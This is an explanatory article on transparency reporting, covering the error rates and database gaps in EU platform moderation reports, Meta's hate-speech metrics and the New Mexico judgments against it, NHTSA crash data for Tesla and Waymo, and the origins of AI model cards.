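Precision matters most to people whose posts are removed, since low precision means many removals are wrong, while recall matters most to people who see the violating posts that stay up. A platform can usually raise one at the expense of the other. If it flags posts on weaker evidence, it will catch more violations but also remove more posts that break no rules.

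Recall is the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to review a sample of the posts the system left alone to find the violations it missed. If one post in a hundred breaks the rules, a reviewer must read about a hundred to find one. The Commission's instructions add to the difficulty by specifying accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content". Taken literally, this phrase makes recall meaningless, since the posts the system missed are not among those it removed. Each platform therefore has to decide which posts to count.

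### What eight platforms reported

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the first reports that Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube published using the new template. They also downloaded all 630.27 million statements of reasons that these platforms sent to the database in the second half of 2025.

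Few platforms followed the rule on languages. Facebook and Instagram gave error rates for all 24 official EU languages, LinkedIn for 22 and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest gave only overall rates. Snapchat explained that it doesn't generally track the language of content and used the country as a stand-in, which is reasonable for an app built around pictures. But a country figure can hide the differences between languages that the rule is meant to reveal. A system that works well in French and badly in Dutch would get one middling score for Belgium. The researchers contradict their own account of LinkedIn when they fault it in another passage for reporting by country, but this is probably a slip, because they count three platforms that did so.

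The table gives the overall rates that the platforms reported, except in the last column, which is calculated from the other three using a formula explained below.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 1.0000 | 0.9600 | 0.5200 | At most about 1% |
| Instagram | 1.0000 | 0.9700 | 0.7300 | At most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 0.9900 | 0.9800 | 0.8700 | 7% |
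| Pinterest | 0.9200 | 0.9600 | 0.9300 | 74% |
| Snapchat | 0.8400 | 0.9400 | 0.9500 | 145% (impossible) |
| TikTok | 0.9180 | 0.9760 | 0.9380 | 96% |
| X | 0.9884 | 0.9980 | 0.9865 | 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 0.9892 | 0.8635 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| YouTube, ads | 0.9770 | 0.9627 | 0.9996 | 59% |

YouTube's moderation of user content ranks in the middle of the field on accuracy, ahead of X, Pinterest, TikTok and Snapchat, but its recall is 0.0015, so it caught about one violation in 670. Snapchat has the lowest accuracy but the second-highest recall for user content, after X.

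### Working backwards from the error rates

Accuracy, precision and recall together determine how common violations were among the items tested. Call that share *v*, and write *A*, *P* and *R* for accuracy, precision and recall. The system misses a share 1 − R of the violations, which is v(1 − R) of all items. It correctly flags vR of all items. Of everything it flags, a share P is right and 1 − P is wrong, so each correct flag comes with (1 − P)/P wrong ones, and wrong flags make up vR(1 − P)/P of all items. Missed violations and wrong flags are the only possible errors, so together they equal 1 − A:

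1 − A = v(1 − R) + vR(1 − P)/P

Solving for v gives

v = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P].

For the invented system above, this is 0.006 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.01, which matches the 100 rule-breaking posts in 10,000.

For YouTube's user content, the formula gives the share of items that break the rules as 0.0108 / (0.9985 + 0.0002), or about 1.1%. In a million items, roughly 10,800 would break the rules. The system would catch about 16 of them, miss the rest, and wrongly flag two or three allowed items. A system that flagged nothing would have the same accuracy to four decimal places, 0.9892. YouTube's accuracy figure therefore reflects how rare violations are and gives almost no information about the system.

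All of this assumes that the three rates describe the same items, which the other platforms' figures give good reason to doubt. Snapchat's rates imply that 145% of items broke the rules. Rounding cannot explain this, because even the most favourable unrounded values give more than 100%. The three figures must therefore come from different sets of items, or be averages over several systems or countries that cannot be combined in this way. TikTok's rates are possible but imply that 96% of the items broke the rules. That cannot be true of everything people post on TikTok, so the company presumably tested items already suspected of breaking the rules. On such a sample, a system that flagged every item would have been right 96% of the time, compared with 91.8% for TikTok's own system.

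The implied shares range from about 1% to 96%, so the platforms seem to have measured quite different things under the same three names. A recall of 0.94 on posts already under suspicion is a much weaker result than the same recall on everything users post. The common template made the numbers look comparable but did not specify which posts to sample.

The recall of YouTube's purely automated decisions may be tiny because its software passes most suspicious videos to human reviewers and rarely acts alone. In that case, YouTube as a whole may catch far more. Trujillo and colleagues also found that YouTube gave ranges instead of averages for automated moderation, so four decimal places may suggest more precision than the company's report contained. YouTube can report very different systems separately, as it did with its recall of 0.9996 for ads, and pooling the two systems would have made both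 figures meaningless.

Facebook's figures show a milder version of the same problem. Its accuracy is 1.0000 and its recall 0.52, so the system classified almost every item correctly but missed nearly half of all violations. Facebook seems to have rounded its rates to two decimals, since all three end in two zeros. If so, its accuracy could be as low as 0.995, and violations could make up as much as 1% of the items. If they made up less than 0.5%, a system that flagged nothing would also have an accuracy that rounds to 1.00. Facebook's accuracy is only about one percentage point above YouTube's, while its recall is some 350 times as high.

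### Checking the totals against the records

The European Commission changed the database's categories to match the reporting template (*Harmonised transparency reporting rules under the Digital Services Act now in effect*, 2025), so outsiders can compare the database with platforms' reports by computer. In March 2026 the Commission presented such checks as a way to find mismatches between platforms' reports and their records. Trujillo and colleagues made this comparison for the most common kind of decision, measures platforms took on their own initiative against content that broke their terms. In principle, the two totals should agree.

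| Platform | In the report (millions) | In the database (millions) | Database as a share of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 171.81 | 183.87 | 107% |
| YouTube, ads | 48.25 | 48.98 | 102% |
| Instagram | 55.92 | 53.09 | 95% |
| Pinterest | 184.34 | 168.57 | 91% |
| TikTok | 258.69 | 169.18 | 65% |
| LinkedIn | 4.01 | 0.15 | 4% |
| Snapchat | 19.79 | 0.69 | 3% |
| YouTube, user content | 29.95 | 0.17 | 0.6% |
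| X | 20.87 | None | 0% |

YouTube reported 29.95 million of these actions against user content, but the database holds only 0.17 million. For ads, the two totals almost match, so practically all of the missing records concern user content. For YouTube as a whole, the reports list 78 million actions and the database holds 49 million, a gap of about a third. Trujillo and colleagues correctly count YouTube's separate files for ads as a departure from the template, but those files made it possible to see that the gap was in user content.

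TikTok has the largest gap in absolute terms, at almost 90 million actions. The gap looks small as a percentage only because TikTok's totals are so large.

Snapchat's report lists fewer notice-based actions than the database but more own-initiative ones. The report has 2,961 actions that followed an Article 16 notice, and the database has 1,755,538. Snapchat may have recorded ordinary user complaints as formal notices in the database and as own-initiative decisions in its report. That would explain the extra notice-based actions in the database, but reclassifying all 1.76 million would raise the database's own-initiative total to only about 2.4 million, compared with 19.79 million in the report.

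X sent the database about 218,000 records, all about illegal content and none about breaches of its own terms. It labelled nearly all of that content synthetic media (computer-generated or altered material). It marked practically all the decisions as made without automation and on the day the content appeared, which Trujillo and colleagues call implausible. X's report lists 388,095 actions after Article 16 notices and 922 after notices from trusted flaggers. The database has no records labelled as either, but X attributed its records to notices of an unspecified kind, so they may include some of these actions. Even if every record were one of them, the database would cover only a little over half of the actions in the report.

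The researchers scored each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. X scored 1 for the database but 4.67 for its report, tying with Facebook and Instagram for the highest report score. The scores depend partly on the researchers' judgement of how much each fault matters, but a journalist who had read only the reports would still have thought X was among the most open platforms.

#### Why the two sources disagree

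Some of the gaps may have harmless causes. The Act does not require a statement of reasons for deceptive high-volume commercial content (mass spam), so a platform that deletes millions of spam comments can count the deletions in its report without submitting them to the database. This could account for much of the gap in YouTube's user content, if spam makes up most of the 29.95 million. It would explain less well why the database has only 210,933 of the 418,761 actions that YouTube reported after Article 16 notices.

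Late filing is another possible explanation. Platforms must submit records "without undue delay", but the median delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X. TikTok sent nothing on 36 days of the half-year, and X sent almost nothing for the first 56 days. Records of decisions from late December would then have reached the database in January, after the period the researchers examined. A delay of 17.6 days would push roughly a tenth of a half-year's decisions past the end of that period, and late records from June would partly offset this loss, so late filing explains at most a small part of TikTok's 35% gap.

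Trujillo and colleagues think that, in some companies, the reports and the database records may come from separate teams that have little contact and interpret the same terms differently. X's contrasting scores fit this explanation well, as do the figures on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but marked no database records as fully automated. Pinterest reported that a very high share of its decisions were purely automated, but 99% of its database records describe human detection followed by a partly automated decision. If two teams in one company interpret "automated" differently, readers cannot be sure which decisions the company's accuracy figure for "automated means" covers.

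The database receives a copy of the notice that a platform owes the user, so a missing copy may mean that nobody told the user why the post disappeared. The reports could also be too high, for example if a company counts one decision several times because it affects several copies of a post. A company might gain from overcounting, since a large number of removals makes it look diligent. The public data are not enough to tell these cases apart. The Commission can ask platforms for the underlying files, and it has already opened formal proceedings against several large platforms, partly over alleged transparency failures.

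#### Checks against outside figures and simple arithmetic

Some errors are visible without the database. X reported more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total. Under the template, a moderator who speaks three languages can count once for each language but only once in the total, so the count for one language cannot exceed the total. Trujillo and colleagues also compared user numbers with official population statistics. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Even after adding 8.5 million businesses and 2 million foreign tourists a month to the population, the researchers found 1.65 reported users for every possible user.

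Google, which owns YouTube, blamed possible overcounting on privacy limits that prevent it from recognising one person on several devices, though the published figures cover only people who had signed in. User numbers have legal consequences because a threshold of 45 million users determines which platforms count as very large. A more careful count would still put YouTube well above the threshold, but it might put a service with fewer users below it.

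Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check each report against the template before publication. The software could catch a wrong language code or an impossible total, and perhaps a set of error rates such as Snapchat's, but it could not show whether a plausible figure is true.

The largest platforms published a second round of reports on the common template in August 2026, covering January to June. Researchers can now test whether the gaps persist or close. If they close, that would suggest the gaps reflected early problems.

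### Meta's proactive rate and prevalence

Even with better filing, the database would omit posts that platforms missed, because it contains only decisions that platforms took. Much the same was true of the best-known voluntary figure that Meta published before the Act applied.

Meta, then called Facebook, regularly published Community Standards Enforcement Reports on how it applied its own rules. The reports included a *proactive rate*, the share of the posts Meta acted on that it had found before any user reported them. For hate speech on Facebook, this rate was about 97% in the first half of 2021. That October, The Wall Street Journal described internal documents that the former employee Frances Haugen had copied. They included a March 2021 estimate by a company team that its automated systems removed posts accounting for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech on Facebook.

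A company can accurately report a high proactive rate while removing little of the hate speech on its platform, because the two rates have different denominators. Suppose that users post 1,000 pieces of hate speech and the company removes 40, having found 39 of them before anyone complained. Its proactive rate is 39 out of 40, or 97.5%, but it has removed 4% of the hate speech. With the same 40 removals, the proactive rate would still be 97.5% if users had posted 100,000 pieces. A reader could easily mistake this rate for the share of all hate speech that the company finds, but it is the share of removed posts that the company found before anyone complained.

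The company replied that it also limits how many people see doubtful posts, in addition to removing posts, and that the better measure is *prevalence*, the share of all content views that are views of violating posts. It estimated prevalence by having reviewers label a sample of views. For hate speech, prevalence had fallen to about 0.05% by mid-2021, or five views in 10,000.

Prevalence is a much better measure than the proactive rate because it includes posts that the platform missed. The European template now requires platforms to describe something similar, "a measure of exposure" to illegal or forbidden content, such as its share of all views. Where applicable, they must also estimate how many people saw such content before the platform acted. But platforms report this in a free-text field, and each chooses its own measure.

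Many people can also see harmful posts even when prevalence is very low. If a teenager looks at 1,000 posts a week and 0.05% of views are of violating posts, they will see one such post every two weeks on average. If the posts reach users at random, about 39% of these teenagers will see at least one in any given week. In practice, some users see far more than others, so fewer people would be affected, but each of them more heavily. A company can therefore publish a prevalence of 0.05% while its own user survey finds a large share of people affected, and both figures can be accurate.

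Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later consulted for Instagram, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 about a survey of this kind in which 13% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported receiving unwanted sexual advances within the previous seven days. Many such advances probably come in private messages, which a figure for content views would not include.

#### The New Mexico judgments

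New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over the safety of children on its platforms. The complaint also raised concerns about Meta's use of prevalence to measure harmful content, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. The jury worked through a checklist of things Meta had allegedly known and failed to disclose, including how common content about teenage suicide was, Lee reported for the Associated Press. In March 2026 the jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and set the penalty at the maximum of $5,000 each, or $375 million.

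In a second phase, a judge sitting without a jury considered whether Meta's platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for harm to a whole community. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (August 2026) held that they were. The judge also found that the enforcement reports, with their prevalence figures, were "insufficient" to tell the public about the risks to young users or to correct Meta's misrepresentations.

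One reason was that hardly anyone would come across the reports. Meta's home page had no direct link to them, and app users had to go through a menu, a help page and a button for community guidelines. Nobody saw them when signing up. This objection also applies to most EU disclosures, which few ordinary users will ever open.

The judge's other reason came from Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness on social media, who testified that the reports assess Meta's "own ability to detect problems" and not how common the problems are. His criticism applies to the proactive rate and the counts of removed posts. It applies less well to prevalence, because a sample of views should also include posts that the detection software missed. A stronger objection to prevalence is that it covers only content that breaks Meta's own rules and averages over all users.

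The judgment contains evidence of what that average may hide. In an internal presentation of June 2023, Meta's researchers wrote that "[t]eens have worse integrity experiences than adults". Integrity is the company's word for its work against harmful content. Another presentation, from August 2022, reported from an analysis of behaviour over one week that 18.3% of teenage Instagram users showed signs of problematic use that week. Prevalence figures measure what people see, not how they use the app, so no breakdown of them, however detailed, would have shown this.

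The judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund for young people. PBS reports that the order also limits users under 18 in New Mexico to 90 hours a month and requires warnings on the platforms. Meta has said it will appeal.

A second New Mexico lawsuit concerned Meta's public statements. In September 2026 another jury in Santa Fe found 26 of 29 statements by the company and its executives wilfully deceptive (Hendrix, 2026, *Eight Years On, Cambridge Analytica Scandal Catches Up With Meta*). Nine of the statements concerned Meta's response to the misuse of Facebook data by Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The jury found violations in every category it considered, including hate speech, misinformation and equal enforcement of the rules (Hendricks, 2026, *Potential $219 billion penalty*).

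The size of the penalty depended on how the jury counted violations. For each of 11 statements in major news outlets, the jury counted 2.1 million violations, roughly one for every person in the state. For each of 15 statements on the company's own channels, it counted 1,386,648, the estimated number of Facebook users in New Mexico. The total was 43.9 million. In October the judge set the penalty at $25 billion, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026). Meta's lawyers had argued for no more than $3.4 billion. They objected that the jury had not found that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements or was harmed by them. The company is likely to appeal, and a higher court could reduce the number of violations.

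## Crash data for automated driving: event reports and company averages

In the United States, companies must report individual crashes of automated vehicles to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, but no federal rule requires them to report the vehicles' mileage. Calculating a crash rate therefore requires mileage that companies choose to publish. Tesla publishes averages that outsiders cannot recompute, while Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes its driverless miles by city and year, which researchers can combine with the federal crash records.

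### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, covers two kinds of technology. A *Level 2* system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, controls steering and speed while a person watches the road. An *automated driving system* (Levels 3 to 5), such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving in at least some conditions.

A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before impact until the crash was over. The 30-second window includes crashes in which the system handed back control too late for the driver to react, but also some in which a person had already been driving for a while.

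Companies have five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. For automated driving systems, the same deadline applies if a vehicle needed towing. Companies must report less serious crashes of these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000 or if the vehicle hit something or crashed on its own. They do not have to report less serious Level 2 crashes. NHTSA can seek penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day from a company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully, with a cap of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

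The original rules were stricter. Some people expected the Trump administration to repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, but NHTSA eased it instead. The third amendment, in force since June 16, 2025, extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five. Companies no longer have to report Level 2 crashes in which a tow was the only serious consequence. The amendment also added the damage thresholds for automated driving systems. Before those thresholds, companies had to report almost any physical contact involving these systems, including when one vehicle scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Totals from before and after June 2025 are therefore not comparable.

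A company must report a crash only once it has "notice" of it, meaning information from any source. In a letter to NHTSA, Consumer Reports (2026) describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators called after a month. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed that programme to send crash data. A carmaker with better monitoring will report more crashes, even if its cars are no more dangerous.

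Some reports also arrive late. In September 2025, NHTSA notified Tesla that it had opened an audit of the company's reporting because many of Tesla's reports were about crashes that had happened several months or more earlier (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025).

### What a blanked narrative removes

The public files come in two sets, one for each kind of technology. Each report has coded fields, such as the city, month, vehicle and worst injury, and a *narrative*, the company's written description of the crash. Companies may mark three fields as confidential: the narrative, the software version, and whether the vehicle was within its *operational design domain*, the conditions for which its maker designed the system. To hide words in a narrative, a company must bracket them and send a letter justifying the confidentiality claim, which NHTSA asks companies to keep narrow.

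*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has blanked the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota have blanked practically none. Tesla also withholds the software version and the design domain in nearly all of its reports. It files about 85% of all Level 2 reports, nearly 4,000 so far, so most Level 2 reports have no description of what happened. Lambert notes that Tesla's share is not in itself a sign of danger, since its customers probably drive more miles with such systems than other companies' customers do.

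Tesla leaves at least some of the narratives in its robotaxi reports readable, and these show what the missing text can contain. The coded fields of one report from Dallas in September 2026 describe a crash with a fixed object and a minor injury with hospitalisation. From these fields alone, a reader might have pictured the car driving into a post. According to the narrative, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one of its two passengers later said they had sought medical care. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that another robotaxi filing concerned a collision under a remote operator.

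Outsiders can recover a little of the missing information. Lambert takes the city, month, vehicle, speed and time from a redacted report, converts the time from UTC to local time, and searches local news for a matching fatal crash. This works only for crashes that made the news, and a match may not show what the software did. Because the version field is blank, readers also can't tell whether the car was using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system.

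### Tesla's miles per crash and the composition effect

In 2018, Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for the average number of miles its cars drove between crashes. For the first quarter of 2021, it originally reported about 4.2 million miles per crash with Autopilot on. With Autopilot off, it reported about 2.0 million miles for cars using active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, and about 1.0 million for cars without them.

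These averages compare different kinds of driving. Until late 2022, drivers used Autopilot almost exclusively on freeways, where crashes are less frequent per mile than on city streets. A system that is no safer than a human driver on either kind of road can still look much safer overall because most of its miles are on freeways. This is called a *composition effect*. In the following invented example, the system and the human drivers each cover 100 million miles and have the same crash rate on each kind of road.

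| | Crashes per million miles | System: miles | System: crashes | Human: miles | Human: crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeways | 0.2 | 90 million | 18 | 30 million | 6 |
| City streets | 1.0 | 10 million | 10 | 70 million | 70 |
| All roads | | 100 million | 28 | 100 million | 76 |

The system crashes once every 3.6 million miles and the human drivers once every 1.3 million, so the company could advertise 63% fewer crashes. Even if the system were 20% more dangerous than people on both types of road, it would have 33.6 crashes and still appear 56% safer.

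Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, compared Teslas on Autopilot with Teslas that had only active safety features on. In Tesla's figures, the cars on Autopilot crashed 43% less often per mile, but the difference shrank to 10% when Goodall adjusted for road type, using a study that recorded how drivers used the same models. Adjusting for the age of Tesla owners, which matters for comparisons with the general public, would raise the reported crash rates by 11%.

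The remaining 10% is not proof that Autopilot prevents crashes. Drivers choose when to switch it on, and may do so in better weather or lighter traffic. The road mix is also estimated from a sample of drivers who may not be typical of Tesla's customers. Goodall could not compare Tesla's crash rates with the general public's because Tesla had not made clear how severe a crash had to be to count.

#### Tesla's revised figures

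Goodall could do this analysis partly because Tesla then reported manual driving in two categories. From the second quarter of 2021 it reported only one, and in January 2023 it revised the earlier quarters to match. The old figures are still available in the Internet Archive and in published research, and Goodall (2024) compared them with the revised ones in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*. The table gives crashes per 100 million miles for the first quarter of 2021.

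| | Original report | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot on | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| Autopilot off, active safety features on | 48.8 | No longer reported |
| Autopilot off, active safety features off | 102.2 | No longer reported |
| Autopilot off, all cars | Not reported | 101.6 |

In the original report, cars with safety features on and Autopilot off crashed about twice as often as cars on Autopilot. The revised report compared Autopilot only with all manual driving, in which cars crashed 4.7 times as often.

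Tesla explained that it had removed duplicate events, crashes without an airbag or similar deployment, and faulty mileage records. These are good reasons to correct a figure, but the corrections changed Autopilot's rate by only 3.6% on average, and they do not explain the combined rate for manual driving. If Tesla had pooled its two categories of manual driving, the result would lie between 48.8 and 102.2, closer to the rate for whichever category had more miles. A result of 101.6 implies that Tesla's customers drove 99% of their manual miles without active safety features. But automatic emergency braking in a Tesla turns on at the start of every drive, and a study of cars of several makes found 93% of such systems turned on. In eight of the 11 quarters with both sets of figures, the combined rate was higher than both rates it supposedly combined.

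Goodall suggests that Tesla may have left out some of the data on driving with safety features on, or may define "active safety features" in an unusual way. Goodall reaches no conclusion, because Tesla does not publish the number of crashes or miles behind its rates.

Tesla's newer reports on FSD separate highway miles from other miles, which removes the crudest form of the composition effect. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter by a critic of the company, says the non-highway share of miles rose from 36% in the November 2025 report to 42% in the October 2026 report. At the crash rates in the invented example, that shift alone would raise the overall crash rate by about 10%, so a worse average would not prove that the software had become worse.

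Motorhead also counted Tesla's Level 2 crashes with airbag deployment in NHTSA's file. From January to September 2026, it found 414 on non-highway roads, up 186% from a year earlier, and 536 on highways, up 160%. The 2025 amendment did not cause this rise, because airbag crashes were reportable before and after it. Motorhead argues that crashes grew faster than miles. That may be right, but Tesla's mileage figures cover FSD, while the crash file includes both FSD and Autopilot, and Tesla blanks out the field that would separate them.

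### Waymo's miles and the federal crash file

Because Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, outsiders can calculate a crash rate without relying on the company's own crash count. The most thorough attempt is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. It started with every report from July 2021 to December 2024 on Level 4 vehicles, which can drive without human supervision within set conditions.

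| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| Records in NHTSA's file | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing repeat reports | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads with the automation on and a usable narrative | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police | 159 |
| Of these, crashes of Waymo vehicles with no human driver | 64 |

Waymo's vehicles drove about 50 million driverless miles in this period, so 64 crashes is a rate of 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same cities had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, excluding freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%.

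The researchers had to judge from each narrative whether someone would have called the police, and the result depends heavily on that judgement. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than the human rate. If only the 25 clearest cases count, Waymo's rate is 0.5 per million miles, 88% less than the human rate. Comparing all 372 crashes with the human rate would be unfair, because few people call the police about a scratched bumper but Waymo had to report such crashes. The judgements look reasonable, since police were involved in 68% of the crashes the researchers considered clearly reportable but only 16% of those they ruled out.

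None of this would have been possible with Tesla's blank narratives. Even here, companies had redacted part of nearly every narrative, and a few were entirely blank.

The 68% figure is an average over four quite different cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes. But the mix of cities does not distort the total much. If human drivers had divided their miles among the cities as Waymo did, their crash rate would have been about 3.8 instead of 4.06, and Waymo's would have been 67% lower than that.

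#### Objections to the human benchmark

Differences within cities are harder to remove. Almost half of Waymo's 64 crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. This may mean that Waymo drives more on slow streets, but nobody publishes mileage by speed limit, so the researchers could not adjust for it. As they also note, the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a vehicle could beat it and still be less safe than a careful driver.

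Injury figures also depend on how many people are in the cars. Of the 64 Waymo cars, 31 were empty when they crashed, which accounts for part of Waymo's 81% lower rate of injury crashes. Correcting for this makes sense when judging how well the software drives, but the correction would hide a real benefit if the question is how many injuries were avoided.

The study had too little data to show much about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes, but human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles of this kind of driving. A driver as dangerous as the average person would have had about a one-in-three chance of covering that distance without a fatal crash.

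Waymo's own figures now cover a much longer distance, 271 million driverless miles. In September 2026 the company reported that over those miles its cars had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). It claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Loupia (2026) notes in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that Waymo had not previously expressed its results as crashes avoided.

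Nobody can list the 841 crashes, because 841 is the difference between an estimate of the injury crashes human drivers would have had and a count of those Waymo's cars had. Since 841 is 82% of about 1,025, Waymo's benchmark must predict about 1,025 injury crashes for human drivers, and its own cars must have had about 185. Those totals give rates of 3.8 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.7 for Waymo, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.49 and 0.28. The percentage reductions almost agree, but the rates differ by a factor of about 2.5.

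Much of this gap probably comes from how each side treats unreported crashes. People don't report around a third of injury crashes to the police. Waymo's researchers have added an estimate of the missing crashes to the human total, while the IIHS team removed minor crashes from Waymo's. Either method can be sound, but mixing them by comparing Waymo's 0.7 with the IIHS figure of 1.49 for people gives a reduction of about 54%. The cities and roads have also changed since 2024, and human crash rates vary widely by place. On freeways, drivers in Atlanta have injury crashes about 3.5 times as often per mile as drivers in Phoenix. If Waymo's human benchmark were 20% too high, the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 670, and the reduction from 82% to 78%.

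An outside team using a different method got a similar percentage, which is reassuring. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that Waymo welcomed the study as confirmation of its earlier figure of 79% fewer injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. But both calculations use mileage data that Waymo publishes voluntarily and could stop publishing.

### Crashes without miles

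For the other robotaxi companies, the study counted crashes but did not calculate crash rates. Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary that ended its driverless service in 2023, had 50 crashes that people might have reported to the police, and Amazon's Zoox had 10. Such crashes made up about 35% of Cruise's reported crashes and 18% of Waymo's. Without Cruise's mileage, it is unclear whether it had serious crashes more often than Waymo or minor crashes less often.

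Tesla's newest robotaxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in the two months after its service opened, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). To turn that count into a rate, the closest available figure is for fleet size. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a one-page notice about a petition on speeding in school zones, gives an estimate of about 1,000 Tesla robotaxis of both models. If all 1,000 were Cybercabs driving 50 miles a day, the rate would be about 2.7 crashes per million miles. At 150 miles a day, it would be 0.9. With fewer Cybercabs at the same mileage, the rate would be higher, and a reader would still have to separate minor crashes from serious ones before comparing it with the human rate.

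Carmakers and safety researchers agree that the lack of miles and vehicle numbers is a weakness in the data, but draw opposite conclusions. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the industry's trade association, told NHTSA that without these figures the data are of limited use for analysis. Its proposed changes don't include reporting miles. Instead, it asks NHTSA to stop collecting Level 2 reports, because about half of new vehicles now offer such features and companies must review every crash they hear about. It also wants to shorten the 30-second window to five seconds, as in European rules, which would exclude a crash if the driver had taken over ten seconds before it.

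The IIHS (2026) asked NHTSA to require monthly mileage by location for whole fleets, forbid companies from redacting entire narratives, and keep one up-to-date record per crash. It also questioned why companies may hide road names that other federal crash databases publish. If NHTSA dropped Level 2 reports instead, the public would lose its only national record of individual Autopilot and FSD crashes and would have to rely on Tesla's averages.

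## What model developers must publish, and what they print

Developers of general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots, mostly report on tests that they designed, ran and graded themselves, whereas robotaxi companies must report individual crashes to a federal regulator. California, New York and the European Union now require some reporting on such tests, but let developers decide most of the content. Developers usually publish the results in model cards and system cards, which predate these laws. "Model Cards for Model Reporting", the paper that proposed model cards, recommended reporting results separately for different groups of people, which none of these laws requires.

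### Where model cards came from

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold the programs to software makers, but none of the three companies had published results on the existing benchmarks. Microsoft's documentation warned that its program "may not always be 100% precise", which is true of any such program.

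The researchers collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that about half had lighter skin and half had darker skin. The table gives the share of faces that each program got wrong.

| | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.7% | 34.5% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 12.0% | 0.7% |
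| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.0% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |

The programs were right 88% to 94% of the time overall, and a company could have used those figures to present them as ready for sale. But darker-skinned women made up 21% of the test set and accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have shown only part of this. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for women and 12.9% for darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women.

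The overall error rate also depends on who is in the test set. In an older set called IJB-A, 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men and 4.4% were darker-skinned women. If each program's error rate for each group had stayed the same on that mix of faces, Microsoft's overall error rate would have been 2.2% instead of 6.3%, and IBM's 5.1% instead of 12.1%.

Readers can check the overall rates against the group rates. For Microsoft and IBM, the four group rates, weighted by group size, reproduce the overall rate. For Face++ they give 9.2%, but the reported overall rate is 10.0%. A misprint in the rate for lighter-skinned women would explain the difference, because the two figures agree if that rate is about 10% instead of 6%.

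Gebru also co-wrote *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) with a team mostly from Google. The paper proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record with every trained model. The developer would list the intended uses and the uses it advises against, describe the test data, justify its choice of metrics and give the score threshold used to make decisions. It would also report results for each relevant group and for combinations of groups.

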